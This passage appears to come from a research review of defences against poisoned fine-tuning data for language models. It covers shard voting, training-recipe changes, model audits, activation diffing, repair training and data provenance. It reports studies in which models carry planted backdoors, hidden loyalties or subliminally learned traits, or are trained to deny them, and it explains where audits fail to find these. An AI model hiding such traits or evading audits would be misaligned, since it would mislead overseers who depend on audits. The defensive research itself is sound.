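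Results were much worse for free text. The test used 20 models trained on shards of preference data and measured how many tokens at the start of a response were certified against any change. The basic method certified about six tokens with one poisoned example, but half a token or less on average with nine. Certificates against a particular harmful response covered more tokens, 20–25 with one poisoned example and 8–9 with nine.

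Voting can help even where the certificate gives no protection. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a particular company, politician or issue, which put poison in every shard. The most successful attack made models mention Tesla, and voting cut its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%, possibly because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. Splitting the data should help most against backdoors that need a certain number of examples, because 250 poisoned examples become 12 or 13 per shard, and less against a bias that depends on the poisoned fraction, which stays the same in each shard.

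*Defense via Consensus* (2026) counters subliminal learning by using agreement between models trained on data from several teachers. According to Egan and colleagues, this stops the combined system from showing a trait that a minority of the datasets carry, though each affected model still learns it.

The shard certificate applies to optimised text because it makes no assumption about how the attacker wrote the poison. However, it holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples. With 500 shards of 100 examples each, poisoning 1% of the examples is enough to put one in every shard. A developer who takes the whole dataset from the attacker gets no protection. The experiments used ordinary poison, so it is unknown how well voting works against optimised text beyond the certified number.

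### Changing the training recipe

An attacker who optimises poison has to simulate the victim's training, so a developer might disrupt the attack by training differently, for example by using SGD instead of Adam. Thrush and colleagues did not test this defence, because they never trained a model with SGD on data from a generator optimised for Adam. Dataset Policy Gradient did fail with SGD, but in those experiments the attacker simulated SGD when training the generator. They tested each generator with the optimiser simulated during its training, except in the language experiment, where they trained models with Adam on data from the SGD generators.

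Changing the optimiser might not work against a pattern of signs such as the QR code. In the first training step, Adam and SGD move each weight in the same direction and differ only in how far. Their updates diverge over many steps, but part of the pattern could survive. A behaviour also depends on how far each weight moves, so changing the optimiser might disrupt it more. Plain SGD stopped subliminal learning, for example. However, developers mostly use Adam for good reasons, and switching could make the model worse at its intended task.

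Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning may be a more practical change. Full fine-tuning, with a lower learning rate, greatly weakened the effect of the poisoned poems. It also prevented subliminal learning in several models, but neither experiment used optimised text. Smaller changes are probably not enough on their own, since the Spanish data from Dataset Policy Gradient kept its effect when the software and the length of training changed.

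Starting from a different model should help most against poison that depends on one model's exact weights, such as the number lists in subliminal learning. For optimised text, the clearest transfer was between two closely related models, the instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama 3.2. Switching to an unrelated model could still defeat a hidden pattern, but it would do little against text that openly teaches the behaviour.

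The data mixture is the easiest part of the training recipe to change, but the effects of changing it are the hardest to predict. Adding trusted clean data can weaken a constant bias but strengthen a backdoor. A mixture that the attacker did not expect could also make text optimised with Adam almost useless. For this protection, a developer would need to add far more clean data than the tenth that Thrush and colleagues mixed in, and keep it private so that an attacker cannot include it when simulating training.

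## Checking the trained model and the origin of the data

If poison gets past the filters and the training defences, the developer can still look for its effects in the finished model. The training examples may show no sign of the behaviour they teach, but that behaviour must appear in some of the model's answers to be useful to the attacker. To detect it, the developer has to find prompts that bring it out, which is difficult without knowing what the behaviour is.

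### Questioning the model

In direct questioning, the developer asks the model about itself, for example whom it is loyal to or what it should avoid mentioning, and another language model judges the answers. In a prefill audit, the developer writes the first words of the reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model completes the sentence. In an automated audit with Petri, an open-source tool, one model interviews the suspect model over many turns and another scores the conversation.

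Draganov and colleagues tried all three methods on models trained on their pro-Reagan data, which consisted of short answers that their filters had failed to clean. GPT-5 judged the models' answers to the direct questions and their completions of the prefilled sentences. Petri scores run from 0 to 10 and measure how much a model's behaviour warrants attention.

| Audit | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B | Clean Gemma-3 |
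|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, judged suspicious | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Direct questions, judge identified steering | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct questions, judge mentioned Reagan | 40% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefilled sentences, judged suspicious | – | – | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Petri, default instructions | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Petri, told to look for favouritism | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 |

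With direct questions, the judge flagged the poisoned models every time, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. If one model in a hundred were poisoned, a developer would investigate about 30 clean models for each poisoned one. The judge often failed to identify what was wrong, and for two of the four poisoned models it never mentioned Reagan. The only control was a Gemma model, so the results for the other three poisoned models also reflect differences between models.

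Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. With the default instructions, three of the four poisoned models scored within 0.4 points of the clean model. When the interviewer was told to look for favouritism, the poisoned GPT-4.1 scored lower than the clean model. In general, the audits found conditional behaviours less often.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test on models trained to deny what they were doing. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained it not to confess. They made 56 models by varying the training methods. An investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each one and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

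The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary conversation. Letting it prefill replies made no difference by itself, but success rose to 51.6% when a helper model wrote many varied prompts and openings for it. The best tool, at 58.0%, also used a helper, but had the suspect model continue plain text instead of using the chat format.

Giving the investigator Petri transcripts lowered its success rate to 30.9%, although they helped with some behaviours. With the transcripts, it recognised a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it was worse at recognising a concern for animal welfare. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's default instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. This may partly explain why Petri missed a fondness for Reagan.

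Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents that described the behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Poisoned fine-tuning data usually consist of demonstrations, so the lower success rates are more relevant here. However, someone who only supplies data cannot add a separate training stage to teach denial and would have to teach it through the same dataset.

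### Comparing answers before and after fine-tuning

A developer who still has the original model can compare it with the fine-tuned one instead of guessing which questions would reveal poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for poison that affects one kind of task, such as writing poems. The audit needs only the two models' outputs, including the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

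The audit covers 141 kinds of task. The original model writes up to 64 tokens in reply to each prompt, and both models then predict every next token of that same text. If $p$ is the fine-tuned model's prediction, $q$ is the original's and $m$ is the average of the two, their disagreement is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the models agree and never exceeds 0.69. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the fine-tuned one gives them 90% and 10%, the disagreement is about 0.10.

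Harmless fine-tuning also makes a model disagree with the original, so the audit samples full answers from both models on the three tasks where they disagree most. It then searches for phrases of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. If one such phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers, the audit reports the model as poisoned.

The researchers tested this on 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones. Detection depended on how well the attack worked. With a threshold of 60%, the audit is bound to miss many weaker attacks, and the average success rate in the earlier experiments with poisoned poems was only 38.8%. The audit could also miss an opinion that the model words differently each time, because no single phrase would recur often enough. Access to the models' internal states did not help the audit find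 the affected task.

### Comparing activations

Internal states can be more revealing when the developer doesn't know which task to examine. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the change in the activations $h$ of the middle layer:

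$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, but the average change still contained traces of it. To read these traces, the researchers inserted the change into the model's activations and noted which words it then predicted. They also added the change while the model was writing to see what it wrote about. With a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the predicted words included "cat" and "kitty", and a joke about a barista became one about cats.

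They then gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 models, most of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, asking each at most five questions. An investigator without the activation results did so for 39%, with fifty questions. Details were harder to identify. The investigator with the activation results scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the one without them.

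The method needs the model from before fine-tuning as a reference, but not a second copy fine-tuned on clean data. The reference can be somewhat out of date. In a smaller test, the investigator did about as well with a version from before chat training. But if the starting model already contained the poison, subtracting its activations would remove the evidence.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are so clear because every training example in these datasets shared a theme. When they added one unrelated example for every ten on the theme, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the investigators mostly failed. A poison set that makes up 1% of a varied dataset is far more diluted than that, so the 91% is weak evidence of how often the method would find one.

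Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that dilution has a less regular effect. They used several training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. They then searched for the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

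The oracles did worse on students, models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers. They identified the quirk in students 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained on the quirk data directly. A developer who fine-tunes on synthetic data is training a student of this kind. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the quirk is harder to identify in a student because the teacher's answers express it more naturally than purpose-made training data does. They also found that the strongest results generally required a reference model. Their models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

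### Reading concepts in the data

The same kind of tool can predict what a model will learn from data before it is trained on them. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

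They grouped related features into concepts and grouped the response pairs by subject. For each pair $i$ and concept $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be positive if the concept appears more in the chosen response and negative if it appears more in the rejected one. If $n_k$ of the $n$ response pairs belong to subject group $k$, the signal for concept $m$ in that group is

$$s_{k,m} = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\ \text{in group}\ k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-n_k}\sum_{i\ \text{outside it}} u_{i,m}$$

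A large positive value suggests that the data encourage the concept when that subject comes up. Subtracting the average for other subjects matters because chosen responses may contain more of many concepts simply by being longer.

Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci, a widely used public dataset. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed in the model's answers ($R^2 = 0.9$). A version that looked for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt had an $R^2$ of 0.58. The method also revealed that some of the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. Nobody had planted those examples, so this is good evidence that the method can find problems its users were not looking for.

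The method needs no clean reference model, only the model about to be trained and an autoencoder for it. But the rejected responses serve as the reference, and ordinary fine-tuning data have none. A developer could perhaps substitute a trusted model's answers to the same prompts, although the comparison would then also pick up harmless differences in style. The method would probably miss poison that works through tiny changes in wording, because such changes need not correspond to any concept.

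### A change with no behaviour to find

The QR code in GPT-2's weights is an extreme case for all these audits. It was not meant to affect what the model writes, so auditors can't expect to find it by questioning the model. They can see it only by subtracting the original weights from the trained ones in the block that Thrush and colleagues chose.

A developer with both sets of weights could do the same subtraction everywhere. A QR code would be fairly easy to find, because it has standard markers in three corners and GPT-2's last layer contains only about 38 million blocks of the right size. Without such markers, the pattern would look like the mix of increases and decreases that any training produces. Comparing activations would probably not help either, because the code involves only 441 of that layer's roughly 39 million weights.

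### Repair by further training

A developer who suspects poison but cannot identify it might train the model further on clean data. This appeared to work when Sanderson and colleagues used clean preference data to remove a backdoor they had planted during supervised fine-tuning. Two common training methods, DPO and PPO, both worked in Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The researchers scored the answers with a separate model trained on clean data. After the clean training, answers to prompts with the trigger scored about the same as those from a model that had never been poisoned.

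But a little poison in the preference data easily restored the backdoor, so Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training "deactivates rather than eliminates" it. A developer who tested the model after clean training could not tell whether the backdoor was gone or only inactive.

The test was also unusually favourable to repair, because the clean data taught the model to prefer harmless answers to harmful requests, which directly contradicts the planted behaviour. If the poison had planted a preference for a brand of tea, clean data that never mention tea would be less likely to remove it. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples might also work less well than preference training, which penalises bad answers as well as rewarding good ones. The result applies only to clean data used after the poison. In the experiments on homeopathic learning, clean data mixed in with the poison made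 a backdoor work.

A developer who knows the unwanted behaviour can repair the model more precisely. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of a fine-tuning dataset to teach a model traits such as overconfidence or bringing up goblins, and poisoned the same share of the preference data. They then countered each trait during preference training. One method added a prompt that asked for the trait, then removed the prompt after training. Because the prompt already accounts for the trait, training does less to make it a general habit. This and two other methods greatly reduced most of the traits, but all three required knowing what to suppress.

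The QR code itself would probably not survive much further training. The 96 steps that created it could move a weight by only about 0.0005, and Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 can move a weight that far in five steps. But the code would remain intact if the developer used LoRA and left the last layer frozen.

### Where the data came from

Some behaviours may be easier to keep out of a model than to detect after training. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students on a teacher's outputs while excluding the words that revealed the teacher's trait. When the trait was a preference for one named company, the student's probability of naming it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. Comparing the student with its base model could reveal this preference, and editing the output layer could remove it. Sycophancy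 also passed to the student, at about 63% of the teacher's strength, but all four audits missed it. Madl argues that for hidden conditional behaviours, knowing where the training data came from offers more protection than any check on the finished model.

The most basic protection is to confirm that a dataset is the one its publisher released. NIST's 2025 guidance on attacks against machine learning recommends checking cryptographic hashes for this purpose. A digital signature also confirms who published the hash. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An outsider can then no longer swap both the data and the posted hash without detection.

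A supplier can also record which model wrote each example, with its version, its instructions and the source text. These records have several uses:

- If a generator turns out to be compromised, the developer can remove everything it wrote and retrain.
- The developer can avoid data from close relatives of the model being trained, since they are the likeliest to pass on traits through meaningless text.
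- Grouping examples by generator lets the developer compare average gradients or word frequencies between sources.

Records could also help expose a generator trained with Dataset Policy Gradient. If the supplier says that an unmodified public model wrote the examples, the developer can run that model on the same source texts and compare its output with the supplied examples. If the generator was trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model, its text might differ measurably over thousands of examples. Nobody has tested this, and a supplier could avoid the check by naming a private model.

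The most thorough measure is to keep only the prompts and have a trusted model write new responses. Paraphrasing only weakened the attack in the Phantom Transfer study, but a paraphrase keeps the original response's meaning, whereas a model that never sees the original can't copy its wording or meaning. New responses should remove poison that exists only in the responses, although this too is untested. Poison in the prompts would remain, including any bias in which questions the attacker chose to ask. The method also doesn't suit plain documents such as the Wikipedia rephrasings, which have no separate response to replace. The developer could instead rephrase the original articles again.

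If the model being trained writes the replacement responses itself, it can't learn another model's hidden traits from them. But it also learns almost nothing new, because training on its own unfiltered answers doesn't, on average, push its weights in any direction. A stronger model can teach it more, but may have hidden traits of its own. Replacing the responses also discards what the developer probably wanted from the dataset, such as expert answers or careful reasoning.

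These records help little if the trusted supplier is the attacker. A poisoned dataset would have a genuine signature and a matching hash, and the supplier could invent the entries about who wrote what. Provenance can show who supplied the data and whether anyone has changed them since, but not the supplier's intent. It also can't reveal that an honest supplier used a generator somebody else had poisoned, though accurate records would help to trace the problem later.

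Knowing the source of every example lets a developer limit how much any one supplier contributes and makes an audit more useful. If a model shows an unexplained preference and its data came from ten suppliers, the developer can train ten more models, each without one supplier's data, and see whether the preference disappears in any of them.
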